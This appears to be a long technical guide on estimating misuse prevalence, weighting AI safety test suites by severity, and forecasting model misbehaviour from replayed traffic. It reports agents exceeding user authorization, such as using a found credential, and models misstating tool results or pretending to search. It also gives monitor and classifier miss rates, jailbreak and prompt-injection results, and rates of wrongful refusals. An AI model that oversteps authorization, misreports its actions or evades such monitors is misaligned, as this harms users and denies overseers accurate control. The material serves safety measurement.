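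A company with two separate ways of finding misuse can improve its estimate slightly with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose its classifier leads to 60 confirmed cases and outside tips lead to 40, with 20 cases in both groups. The classifier found half of the cases that came in as tips. If it also finds half of all cases, there are 120 in total, and both methods missed 40 of them. The true number is probably higher, because both methods easily find blatant cases and may miss the well-hidden ones.

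#### Why zero reports prove little

A lack of reported cases in a category doesn't justify an estimate of zero. If each case had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no reports from 100 cases, and still a 5% chance from 300.

The real reporting rate can be much lower. For 2024, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching cases of self-harm in the AI Incident Database, against their estimate of 2.4 million conversations with bad replies. Even if that estimate is 100 times too high, the database holds fewer than one in 10,000 of those conversations. For 2025 the count rose to at least 10,014, mainly because two entries each covered many instances. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so its part of the increase reflects the company's decision to publish a number rather than a surge in harm.

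Records of agent failures have the same weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogs publicly disclosed failures, gets its largest block of records from one independent research site. Companies with mature disclosure programs are also more visible in it. A product with no entries may be safe, or its maker may not disclose failures. Reported cases are still useful as a minimum and as examples to build tests from.

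### Asking experts

Where no source comes close, the remaining option is to ask people who know the field. Structured expert judgement is a set of procedures for asking them without letting the most confident person decide. In one common version, each expert independently writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers, and an organizer combines them.

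*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used this procedure with nine cybersecurity experts. For a single model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a rationale. The process can take weeks or months, but an evaluator who needs only a few group rates could finish much sooner.

Experts are usually too sure of themselves. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts also answered test questions from their own fields, whose answers the organizers knew or would later learn. About three quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of whether their ranges contained the truth as often as they should.

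The result depends heavily on how the organizer combines the experts' answers. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their best guesses was 533, but combining their full ranges into one distribution and taking its middle gave a figure close to 200. Averaging the ends of the ranges is also a mistake. If one expert thinks that 0.01% to 0.03% of API tasks are harmful and another thinks 1% to 3%, the averages run from about 0.5% to 1.5%. That leaves out all of the first expert's range and most of the second's, while a combined distribution would include both.

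Cooke developed the method of giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions. He and his colleagues found that it beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. Critics doubt that a short test can identify the better experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument that ten questions are too few, and that detecting a modest difference in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke and colleagues responded by testing whether the differences between experts were only luck. They shuffled the experts' answers within each panel. If luck were the only cause, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Experts therefore differ in skill, though a ten-question test may still rank the members of one panel badly.

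The test questions for an estimate of the request mix could ask for rates that a company has measured but not yet published. Published rates are less useful because the experts may have read them. Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee a good score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that domain experts did no better overall than superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, on 38 near-term questions about AI and other risks. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had also underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks. Forecasters who underestimate new AI abilities may also underestimate the misuse that follows.

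Language models can now replace the panel. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports accurate and well-calibrated estimates from simulated experts on three benchmarks and three repeated studies. This would save months, but some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were wary of such a new method. There is also no published figure for the harmful share of agent traffic to check the estimates against, so agreement among the models might only mean that they had learned from the same few sources.

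### Whether so wide a range is any use

A sceptic could say that the worked example only makes ignorance look precise. Its inputs are judgements, the upper end of its range is 13 times the lower end, and anyone who wants a particular conclusion can pick the end that supports it. Many of the workshop participants had a similar worry that detailed risk models can look accurate while resting on poor data.

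This is a good argument against quoting the midpoint, but whether the range is too wide depends on the decision it informs. The earlier example compared a model that carries out 5% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of benign ones with a stricter model that carries out 1% and refuses 3%. Switching to the stricter model adds about 106 wrongful refusals for each harmful compliance it prevents if 0.47% of requests are harmful, and about 1,350 if 0.037% are.

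A designer needs a better estimate only if the number of wrongful refusals they would accept to prevent one harm lies between 106 and 1,350. If the harm is a fake restaurant review and the designer would accept at most ten, the more lenient model is better across the whole range. The stricter model is better across the range for a designer who would accept 10,000 to prevent a working attack on a hospital. The worked example showed that the API is the place to start improving the estimate.

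Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may disagree widely about the size of a risk and still rank the possible remedies in the same order, which may be all a decision requires. They add that a rough estimate can be enough to set priorities, but enforcing a safety threshold may call for conservative upper-end estimates. A company that has promised to keep harmful tasks below 0.3% can't use a range of 0.037% to 0.47% to show that it has done so.

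### A template for reporting the estimate

Mengesha and colleagues begin every estimate with one sentence that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event to count and over what period. The same discipline works for the request mix. This template uses the worked example, with the range rounded so that it doesn't look more precise than it is:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
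| Unit | One task, from the user's first instruction to the agent's last action |
| Definition | The user asks for something that the usage policy of 1 December 2026 prohibits. Dual-use requests and instructions planted in web pages are counted separately. |
| Period | Forecast for January to March 2027 |
| Population | All users of the coding tool, browser and API, excluding known testers |
| Sources | For each group: the source, its date, its original unit, and the factor added for each difference |
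| Range | 0.04% to 0.5%; up to 1.6% if readers could recognize only 30% of harmful tasks. The API contributes most to the upper end. |
| Next revision | 1 April 2027, or earlier after a new model, tool, price or policy, or if one customer exceeds 10% of harmful tasks |

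## Weighting a test suite by frequency and severity

Making a forecast requires combining an estimate of the request mix with test results. Published test suites seldom allow this directly, because their designers chose the numbers of harmful and benign items for other purposes.

### How designers fill their suites now

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), an early test suite for agents, set a pattern that later suites still follow. It contains 110 harmful tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, copyright and terrorism, with four versions of each task. Every harmful task has a benign counterpart on the same topic, so the ratio of harmful to benign tasks is one to one. The suite deliberately excludes dual-use tasks.

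The main result, the harm score, is the average share of each harmful task that the agent completes. A refusal scores zero, but an agent that tries and fails also loses points. A low score may therefore mean that the agent refuses harmful tasks or that it fails at them, so a forecast needs the separate refusal rate. Each category has ten tasks, so copyright counts as much as terrorism.

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a phone through its screen. It uses 1,381 tasks to check whether an agent refuses at the first step, 144 to compare its actions with recorded runs, and 50 to test agents on real phones. All of these tasks are harmful. A separate set of 144 benign tasks is used only to test whether models can recognize harm, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect refusal rate.

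The team took its categories from six laws and regulations and 34 official disclosures of violations. Harassment and abuse make up 38.1% of the original tasks and fraud 11.5%. These shares reflect what authorities publicize more than what people ask their phones to do. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro refused 7.5% of all tasks at the first step, but 11.5% of the harassment tasks and only 2.8% of the fraud tasks. If most real misuse were fraud, the 7.5% figure would greatly overstate how often the model refuses misuse at the first step.

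Other suites test the monitor that watches an agent. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts, including some in which a harmful goal is split into innocent-looking steps and some in which instructions are planted in what the agent reads. They don't report F1, a common score that combines precision and sensitivity, because a benchmark contains far more misuse than real traffic. One of their monitors caught 94% of the attacks split into steps while flagging no more than 10% of benign transcripts. At those rates, its F1 would be 0.92 on an evenly mixed suite and 0.02 if one transcript in 1,000 were harmful.

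| Suite | Harmful to benign items | What the main score can mean |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 1 to 1 | How much of an openly malicious task the agent completes, with all categories equal |
| Phone-agent tests | All harmful | How often the agent refuses or completes misuse of the kinds that authorities disclose |
| Monitoring benchmark, split-up attacks | 582 to 583 | How many attacks a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms |
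| Monitoring benchmark, planted instructions | 1,881 to 947 | The same, for attacks that come from the agent's surroundings |

None of these scores is a rate of failure in deployment. Most safety benchmarks also don't account for how severe a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

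### Why copying the real mix fails

If a designer tried to fix this by giving the suite the same proportions as real traffic, it would contain very few harmful requests. Suppose 99% of an agent's requests are benign, 0.9% dual-use, 0.099% ordinary harmful and 0.001% catastrophic, such as a request for help attacking a power grid. A proportional suite of 1,000 items would hold about one harmful request and have a 1% chance of containing a catastrophic one. Collecting 100 catastrophic requests this way would take about 10 million items.

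The remedy is to choose the number of items in each stratum deliberately and correct for that choice afterwards. Each item gets a weight:

weight = real share ÷ suite share

If benign requests are 99% of traffic but 40% of the suite, each benign item has a weight of 2.475. If catastrophic requests are 0.001% of traffic but 20% of the suite, each catastrophic item has a weight of 0.00005. The weighted results then reflect the mix of requests in the traffic.

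Weighting can change the picture a great deal. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common such prompts are in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual ones, so its failure rate was about seven times higher for sexual content. But sexual prompts were also about 120 times as common. By the formula, the model would answer about 9,000 sexual prompts per million queries and 11 about self-harm, a ratio of roughly 800 to one. (The paper's own table gives 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

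These counts don't say which failures matter more, so the designer also needs a severity for each stratum. That leads to two totals:

expected harm = Σ (prevalence × compliance rate × severity)

expected wrongful refusals = Σ (prevalence × refusal rate), summed over requests that the agent should help with

### The four strata worked through

Suppose a designer writes 1,000 items and gets these invented results. The agent should answer dual-use requests in general terms, so it can fail on them by refusing or by giving dangerous detail.

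| Stratum | Real share | Items | Weight | Wrongly refused | Harmfully answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 99% | 400 | 2.475 | 4 (1%) | – |
| Dual-use | 0.9% | 200 | 0.045 | 30 (15%) | 20 (10%) |
| Ordinary harmful | 0.099% | 200 | 0.00495 | – | 20 (10%) |
| Catastrophic | 0.001% | 200 | 0.00005 | – | 2 (1%) |

The designer counts one ordinary harmful answer as one point of harm. A dual-use answer with too much detail counts as 0.1, because most people who get it mean no harm, and a catastrophic answer counts as 10,000.

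A million real requests would include 9,000 dual-use ones. The agent would answer 900 of them in dangerous detail, which adds 90 points. It would carry out 99 of the 990 ordinary harmful requests, which adds 99 points. It would carry out 1% of the 10 catastrophic requests, or 0.1 requests on average, which adds 1,000 points. The total is 1,189 points per million requests, and 84% of it comes from the catastrophic stratum.

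The agent would also wrongly refuse 9,900 benign requests and 1,350 dual-use ones, a total of 11,250 per million. Most of the requests it wrongly refused in the suite were dual-use, but in real traffic most would be benign.

Both totals depend on prevalences that the designer may know only roughly. This table changes one prevalence tenfold at a time and adjusts the benign share to compensate.

| Change | Harm points per million requests | Wrongful refusals per million requests |
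|---|---|---|
| None | 1,189 | 11,250 |
| Dual-use ten times as common | 1,999 | 22,590 |
| Dual-use a tenth as common | 1,108 | 10,116 |
| Ordinary harmful ten times as common | 2,080 | 11,161 |
| Ordinary harmful a tenth as common | 1,100 | 11,259 |
| Catastrophic ten times as common | 10,189 | 11,249 |
| Catastrophic a tenth as common | 289 | 11,250 |

The harm total depends mostly on how common catastrophic requests are, which is the hardest prevalence to measure. Wrongful refusals barely depend on it, but they double if dual-use requests are ten times as common. A designer can therefore forecast wrongful refusals fairly well while knowing little about attackers, as long as the estimated share of dual-use requests is about right.

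Severity is multiplied by prevalence, so a tenfold error in either changes the result by the same factor. Catastrophes would contribute one point to a total of 190 if the designer had given them a severity of 10 instead of 10,000.

The test results are uncertain too. Two failures in 200 are compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 3.6%, and that uncertainty alone puts the catastrophic contribution between about 120 and 3,600 points. Even if the agent had failed none of the 200, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would contribute 1,500 points.

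Weights also only correct the balance between strata. If the 200 ordinary harmful items are cruder than real attackers' requests, the 10% is too low no matter how it is weighted.

### How many items each stratum needs

For a fixed number of items, a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman gives the most precise total. It assigns items in proportion to the stratum's real share multiplied by the standard deviation of results within it. When severity counts as well, the rule becomes:

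items in a stratum ∝ real share × severity × √(p × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the failure rate. A stratum gets more items if it is common, if its failures are severe, or if its results vary a lot from item to item.

In the example, the rule divides 1,000 items very differently depending on the total being estimated. For harm, it assigns 946 to the catastrophic stratum, 28 to ordinary harmful requests, 26 to dual-use and none to benign. For wrongful refusals, it assigns 968 to benign requests and 32 to dual-use. Leaving severity out of the harm calculation would give the catastrophic stratum less than one item.

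No single allocation can be best for both, so a designer has to divide the budget, partly according to what each item costs. Benign items are usually cheap, since they can come from ordinary work and a program can often grade them. Raising their number from 400 to 4,000 would cut the standard error of the benign refusal rate from about 0.5 to 0.16 percentage points. Severe agent tasks cost much more. In the phone tests on real devices, a person had to restore the app and the phone by hand after each run, which made those tests costly and hard to scale up. The standard adjustment divides each stratum's number of items by the square root of its cost per item, so a stratum whose items cost 100 times as much gets a tenth as many as it otherwise would.

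The rule also needs failure rates that the designer doesn't know before testing, though a small pilot can supply rough estimates. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a cheaper model instead. They ran it ten times on each question, grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed, and used the disagreement to decide how many questions from each group to grade for the model they were testing. This reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random selection. However, they tested the method on exam-style questions, and a cheaper model may not predict well which harmful requests a stronger model will carry out.

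A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted average is right on average for any allocation, as long as each stratum gets at least one item and its items are drawn at random. Giving every item its own weight is riskier. In their experiments, a method that did this was no better than random selection, because a few items with huge weights dominated the result.

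Designers who don't trust their guesses can use the same number of items from each group. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), which deals with rare events in financial data, gives a formula for how much this helps when the rare and common groups count equally in the score and vary equally. If the rare group is 0.1% of the data, a proportional sample needs about 250 times as many items as an equal split to be as precise. *TS-Neyman* (2026) adjusts the allocation as results come in, but still recommends a minimum number of items for every group, so that designers don't get a precise total while learning nothing about a small group.

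A weighted total rests on fewer items than the suite contains. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives a rough idea of how many:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

For a traffic-wide average such as overall accuracy, the 1,000 items in the example have an effective sample size of about 408, because the 600 non-benign items have almost no weight. For the harm total, which multiplies each item's weight by its severity, the effective sample size is about 208, little more than the 200 catastrophic items alone would give.

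A model may fail only rarely, even on a common request. It may refuse 9,999 times and comply on the next attempt. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 refusals in a row to show that the model complies less than once in 10,000 attempts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding such replies with fewer samples. While the model is still writing, the method shifts sampling toward the unfinished replies that look most informative, then uses weights to correct the estimate for that shift.

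### A real stratified suite: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code normally asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature in March, and it became the default on several plans in August. The strata in the auto mode tests are kinds of agent action rather than kinds of request, because an agent may do something dangerous while trying to help with an innocent task.

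Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three sets used to test its classifier. The first is 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, used to measure how often the classifier interrupts harmless work. The second is 52 real "overeager" actions, where Claude exceeded what the user had authorized, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The third is 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders. The classifier's fast first stage filters every action that reaches it, and a slower second stage rechecks the actions flagged by the first.

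| Test set | Items | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Pooling the two dangerous sets would give a miss rate of about 6%, because the synthetic items outnumber the real ones 19 to one, and that figure would describe neither set. Anthropic kept the sets separate and called the 17% miss rate on the real items "the honest number".

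The 17% miss rate is also the least certain figure. It is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The set is small because a case is included only if Claude attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone notices. The dangerous actions that nobody noticed may also be harder for the classifier to catch. Anthropic used this set to tune the fast filter, so the miss rate on new cases may be higher.

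These results still don't give a forecast, because Anthropic doesn't report what share of actions are overeager. If one action in 10,000 were overeager, then in 100,000 actions the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 8,500 and miss 0.7 overeager ones. With both stages, the classifier would wrongly block 400 and miss 1.7. The second stage would therefore avoid about 7,800 wrongful blocks per additional miss. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, it would avoid only about 780 per additional miss. Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on that unknown share and on whether the additional missed action deletes a scratch file or a production database.

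Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) added more strata. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The miss rate of auto mode's classifier on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

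The classifier's published miss rates are 17%, 5.7%, 11% and 7%. They differ partly because Anthropic changed the classifier between tests, but mostly because the tests covered different kinds of danger. A meaningful average would have to account for how common each kind is.

The same post shows how repeating scenarios can make a test look larger than it is. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.4%. If the ten attempts at a scenario nearly always turn out alike, the test has effectively only 72 independent results, and the limit is about 4%.

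### Operational profiles

Software engineers have weighted tests by expected use for decades. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) credits the idea to John Musa, who in 1993 described the operational profile, a list of what users will do with a program and how often. Testers draw cases from the profile, so the share of tests that fail estimates how often the program will fail in use. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), industry standards support this practice for conventional software, but its use for machine learning was still at an early stage.

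In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) applies the idea to language models. He separates testing to find faults from testing to decide whether a system is reliable enough to accept, which is close to the distinction between stress tests and forecasts. He cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, so the number of faults is a poor measure of reliability.

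A model's score can also change with the profile, even if the model stays the same. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's work resembled the first test and 10% resembled the second, the user would see about 87% correct answers. If those shares were reversed, the figure would be about 59%.

Zhao suggests stating the claim before testing. For a customer-support system, the claim might be that testers are 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. If conversations are independent and come from the right profile, 119 in a row without a serious failure would be enough to support it. Where the frequencies aren't known, he recommends using a range of plausible profiles.

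The analogy has limits when harm is severe. A fault that a single user would encounter once in 5,000 years would still occur about 200 times a year among a million users. Attackers also don't follow a profile, because they look for the fault on purpose. Zhao treats reliability separately from safety and security, which need their own analysis of hazards and threats.

### Which weights to use

Weights matter only if they could change the decision, which requires one option to be better in some strata and worse in others. In one comparison of auto mode with manual approval, a model rated the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The scale ran from 0 for a reversible action to 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. At 7 or above, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared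 with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested, so on this evidence it is better under any severity weights.

Weighting by frequency has the advantage of describing what will happen to users. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that testers who ignore how often inputs occur in use are likely to waste their budget on failures that hardly ever happen. This is convincing for wrongful refusals, since ordinary users don't choose their requests to make the agent fail. The argument is unconvincing for catastrophes, because at a weight of 0.00005 they would barely change the score even if the agent complied every time. In the example, raising compliance with catastrophic requests from 1% to 100% would add about ten harmful answers per million requests to the existing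 999.

Frequency can also be the wrong weight for some decisions. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from chatbots' poor answers to US teenagers about suicide attempts that led to injury. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5, although both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Much of the difference came from ChatGPT's far larger share of users. A regulator could use this ratio to decide where to start, but it would mislead a school choosing between the two models.

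Advocates of severity weights can reply that safety testing is meant to prevent harm, and harms differ enormously. But those differences are hard to quantify. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. Its authors chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, which is sensible for comparing models but doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. *MME-Safety* (2026) has a model score each request from 0 to 10, with lethal or catastrophic consequences at 7 to 10. If a designer used such scores as weights, ten minor harms scored 1 would count as much as one catastrophe scored 10.

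Some harms can be compared in dollars. Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized platform each year. They multiplied the model's failure rate (0.6%), the share of relevant jailbreak attempts (about 1%), the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. The result is roughly $10,000, or over $1 million with damages of $2.9 million, which is near the top of their range. But court awards measure a company's liability, and most harms in a safety suite have no similar measure.

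Equal weights avoid both kinds of guesswork. Anyone can check them, and scores stay comparable from year to year while the traffic changes. This is a good reason to use them in a public benchmark such as AgentHarm, whose designers can't know where people will deploy an agent. But the overall score still depends on how the designer draws the categories. If one designer has a single category for fraud and another splits it into phishing, fake shops and investment scams, fraud counts three times as much in the second suite.

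The last option is to score the agent by its worst category, since attackers will look for the weak spot. An average would let excellent refusals of harassment make up for helping with fraud, even though those refusals do nothing to prevent fraud. Averages over attack methods hide even more. In AgentHarm, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score was 13.5% when testers asked directly and 68.7% when they added a simple jailbreak template. An average of the two would understate the risk from anyone who knew the template.

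The worst result among many categories is partly due to chance. If an agent complies with 5% of requests in each of 20 categories and testers try 50 items per category, the worst category will typically show a compliance rate of about 12%. A developer who tries to fix that category will often be responding to noise. Testers can avoid this by retesting the worst category on new items.

Attackers also can't switch freely between categories. Someone who wants to steal from pensioners has little use for an agent that helps with pirated films, but will try another wording, language or jailbreak. It therefore makes sense to take the worst result across methods of attack within a stratum, and then weight the strata by prevalence and severity. For the catastrophic stratum, where a single success could be unacceptable, a designer may prefer a fixed limit that good results in other strata can't offset.

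These positions suit different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Weighting by frequency is right for forecasting wrongful refusals and everyday misuse, and equal weights are right for comparing models when nobody knows the deployment. Any decision that trades harms against refusals must account for severity, and a limit on rare, severe harm should be based on the worst method of attack.

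### Keeping the strata visible in the report

Because readers may disagree about the weights, a report should let them substitute their own. This form does so for the four-stratum example. The first column of ranges shows how far off the prevalence estimates could be, and the second shows sampling error in the test.

| Stratum | Real share (range) | Items | Failure rate (95% range) | Severity | Contribution per million requests |
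|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 99% (90–99.8%) | 400 | Refused 1% (0.3–2.5%) | – | 9,900 refusals |
| Dual-use | 0.9% (0.09–9%) | 200 | Refused 15% (10–21%); too detailed 10% (6–15%) | 0.1 | 1,350 refusals; 90 points |
| Ordinary harmful | 0.099% (0.01–1%) | 200 | Complied 10% (6–15%) | 1 | 99 points |
| Catastrophic | 0.001% (0.0001–0.01%) | 200 | Complied 1% (0.1–3.6%) | 10,000 | 1,000 points |
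| Weighted total | 100% | 1,000 | | | 11,250 refusals; 1,189 points |

The two totals should stay separate. Adding them would require deciding how many wrongful refusals each harm is equivalent to, and a reader who disagrees with that decision couldn't recover the original figures from the sum.

The report should also name the scoring method used to decide which responses count as failures. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the scoring method that comes with *ForbiddenQuestions*, a set of harmful prompts, rated 97% of models' responses unsafe. Other benchmarks' scoring methods rated between 12% and 45% unsafe on the same prompts. The choice of scoring method can therefore change the measured compliance rate eightfold, which changes the harm total as much as an eightfold error in prevalence. A reader who sees only the total can't detect this.

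Designers should fix the strata, severities and minimum numbers of items before they see any results. Otherwise they could merge a category with poor results into one with good results, or lower its severity, until the total looks acceptable. If the prevalence estimate changes, they can recalculate the totals from the same table without running the tests again, but a new model, classifier or judge requires new tests.

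## Replaying real conversations and checking the forecast

A company whose product is already in use can forecast common failures with deployment simulation, which replays past conversations using a new model. The conversations serve as the tests, and they need no weighting because a random sample contains harmful, dual-use and benign requests in about the same proportions as the traffic. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a comparison of their forecasts with what happened after release.

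The method forecasts bad replies but doesn't estimate the number of harmful requests. However, the rate of bad replies is often the figure that matters when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's 20 categories don't include wrongful refusals, but a company could count those in the same way.

### The five steps

1. **Sample.** The company picks user messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and deletes the rest.
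2. **Replay.** The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close to the real product as possible.
3. **Audit.** An automated search goes through the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Count.** The company adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind, and has a model grade the replies. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
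5. **Check.** After release, the company applies the same grading to real traffic and compares the results.

The replay covers only one reply per conversation, and the prefix still contains the old model's earlier replies. If the old model refused a request and the user gave up, the sample can't show what that user would have asked a more compliant model next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve their estimates.

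### How well the forecasts did

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It forecast 20 kinds of misbehavior for each of the three models that had a predecessor to take prefixes from, making 60 forecasts in all. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the replay and registered new ones on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

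In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviors are hundreds of times as common as others. Anyone who knew roughly which ones were common would get a high correlation, but predicting changes in their rates is harder.

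In the disallowed-content categories, such as hate or help with violence, 13 rates changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes. The exception was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the replay predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 replies per 100,000.

OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, correctly predicted the direction of change in only 7 of the 13 cases. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the results couldn't predict a direction. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.6 that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic. The replay's lead shrinks when small changes are included, with the replay correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

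This selection of the GPT-5.4 forecasts shows how much their quality varied. The figures are bad replies per 100,000.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
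| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted that this would become much rarer, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A company that relies on such forecasts for a safety decision should therefore allow for rates higher than predicted.

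For GPT-5.4, the replay also did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but a test on the average score gave no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives common behaviors far more influence than rare ones, so a large gain on invented tool results and a similarly large loss on made-up facts nearly cancelled out. Before the team corrected a copying error in the old rate for made-up facts, p was 0.20.

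The replay forecast was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Using the old rate as a forecast assumes no change, so it is hard to beat when rates change little. Since a company doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, it should compare the replay forecast with the old rate and investigate any category where they are far apart.

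The replay did better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). But the team corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation.

All of these results compare one grader's counts with later counts by the same grader. If the grader wrongly flags 10 harmless replies in 100,000, it will probably do so before and after release. The forecast will then look accurate even if most of the flags are false. People still have to label some of the replies to find the true rate.

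### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because the replay differs from the real product or because users start asking for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. These prefixes contained requests that users had actually made to GPT-5.4, so any remaining gap between the replay and reality came from the replay environment. Comparing GPT-5.4's replies to these prefixes with its replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes showed the effect of the change in traffic.

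The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software the product uses. They have since fixed this difference.

This is good news for forecasters, since software is easier to fix than an outdated picture of what people ask. However, successive GPT-5 models are similar products with similar users. Traffic could change much more when an agent first gets access to email, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming their results would hold after such a change.

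Rates also change while a single model is in service, as they did with the earlier GPT-5 models, although the largest changes came with a new model. The team had drawn prefixes from a large window of past traffic and now thinks the most recent data might work better. They can't be sure, because changes to the system prompts may explain part of the movement in rates.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

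OpenAI doesn't expect the replay to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Discovering a new kind of misbehavior takes more examples than counting a known one. After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds, assuming their audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times.

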